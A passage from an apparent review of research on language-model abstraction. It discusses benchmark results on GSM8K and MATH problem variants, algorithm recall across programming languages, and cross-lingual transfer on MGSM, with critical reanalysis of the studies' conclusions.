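A solver that has learned the structure of a problem should be able to solve every variant of it. *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,701 variants of 1,121 GSM8K problems and 1,513 variants of 268 MATH problems. The variants of a problem have different numbers but need the same calculation, so one program can solve them all with different inputs.

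The table shows results for three models that answered by writing Python programs. A computer did the arithmetic, which rules out slips in calculation.

| Model | GSM8K originals | GSM8K variants | MATH originals | MATH variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.6% | 80.1% | 93.7% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 96.8% | 77.0% | 96.3% | 66.5% |

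Errors in the answer key probably account for part of these drops. About 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants have a wrong stored answer, which could lower even a perfect solver's score by 8 or 17 points. But Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues report that removing the faulty variants changed the drops only modestly.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on GSM8K problems paired with correct programs. One version of the training data kept the original text. The other replaced names and numbers with labelled variables such as `alice_books`, which brings a problem closer to its kernel. If removing surface details taught abstraction, training on the second version should have worked better.

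The two versions gave almost identical results on GSM8K. Llama's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.2% on the originals and from 69.2% to about 74.6% on the variants, so the gap shrank by less than a percentage point, from 14.4 to about 13.7. For these scores the model always chose the most probable next token, whereas the scores in the table are averages over five randomly sampled answers per problem. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues conclude that training made the models more consistent but not more correct, and that they learned to fail in the same way on every variant.

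Their own counts support a more favourable conclusion for GSM8K. The number of problems where Llama solved the original but failed at least one variant fell from 431 before training to about 212 afterwards. Together with its accuracy on the originals, this implies that Llama solved the original and every variant for about 45% of problems before training and 69% afterwards. These counts are more lenient than the accuracy figures because they accept answers that become correct after rounding. Even so, Llama became more consistent and better at solving whole families of problems.

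The improvement didn't carry over to other conditions. On MATH, the number of problems where Llama solved the original but failed the variant went from 139 to 141 with labelled variables and to 129 with the original text, while accuracy on the originals fell slightly. When Llama reasoned in words on GSM8K instead of writing a program, the number fell only from 611 to about 585. The training apparently taught Llama to write reliable programs for grade-school problems rather than to ignore irrelevant changes in general.

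### Recall in another programming language

The *AR²* solver was trained only on C++ but also gained one point in Python. It may have been able to write suitable Python programs before this training, in which case the programs themselves didn't have to transfer from C++.

*Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) tests how well models reproduce famous algorithms in seven languages: Python, C++, Java, C, JavaScript, Rust and Go. Its benchmark has 599 tasks covering 77 algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes. Each prompt names the algorithm, so the model doesn't have to recognise it. The study's 13 open models averaged 41.2%, ranging from 12.9% to 88.0%.

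Maveli and colleagues argue that these tasks mainly measure recall, because the algorithms are so widely published that models have almost certainly seen them. Adding pseudocode to the prompt did not help on average, which fits this account, but it raised accuracy from 12.9% to 15.8% on the 219 hardest tasks. The form of a task still mattered, since success rates on the same graph algorithm fell by more than 10 points when the prompt gave the graph as a matrix instead of a list of edges.

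A model can recall a solution without copying a program word for word. In a comparison of 2,625 pairs, no two models wrote identical programs, although about 80% of the pairs in a related analysis used the same underlying method. This suggests that models store the method and write it out afresh. But the comparison didn't include the models' training data, so each model could also have copied a different published version. Maveli and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from a program's output alone whether a model recalled a solution or worked it out.

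They also trained GPT-OSS-20B on about 55 of the algorithms in all seven languages and tested it on 22 others. Its score rose from 90.1% to 94.1% with supervised training on correct programs, and to 92.1% with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, its JavaScript score was 14.3 points higher, a difference of three tasks, and its C++ score was 9.5 points lower, a difference of two. When the researchers repeated the supervised training with three other random divisions of the algorithms, the average gain was only 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Tests this small can't establish that learning in one language improves performance in another.

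For the shopkeeper's problem, a solver could recognise the largest-sum exercise and write the well-known program from memory in either C++ or Python. Success in both languages would show that it could recognise the exercise, but not that it could derive the method. A stricter test would use new kernel problems without published solutions, or an invented programming language that the solver has to learn from a short description.

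### Rewrites in other human languages

Translating a problem from English into Bengali changes nearly every word but keeps the computation, so a translation can serve as a rewrite. We know of no test that rewrites algorithmic problems across human languages, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages.

*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Bengali alone. The model's MGSM score rose by 16.8 points in Bengali and by 4.0 points in languages left out of the training, so most of the improvement was specific to Bengali. Training on more languages improved the results in unseen languages.

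*Rewrite What Matters* (2026) trains a rewriter for multilingual questions and leaves the solver unchanged. The rewritten questions raised MGSM scores for several solvers, so presentation matters. This doesn't show that a solver has learned to solve problems regardless of how they are presented. Researchers could test for this by training a solver on English rewrites and then measuring its presentation gap on new problems in Bengali, keeping the programming language the same.
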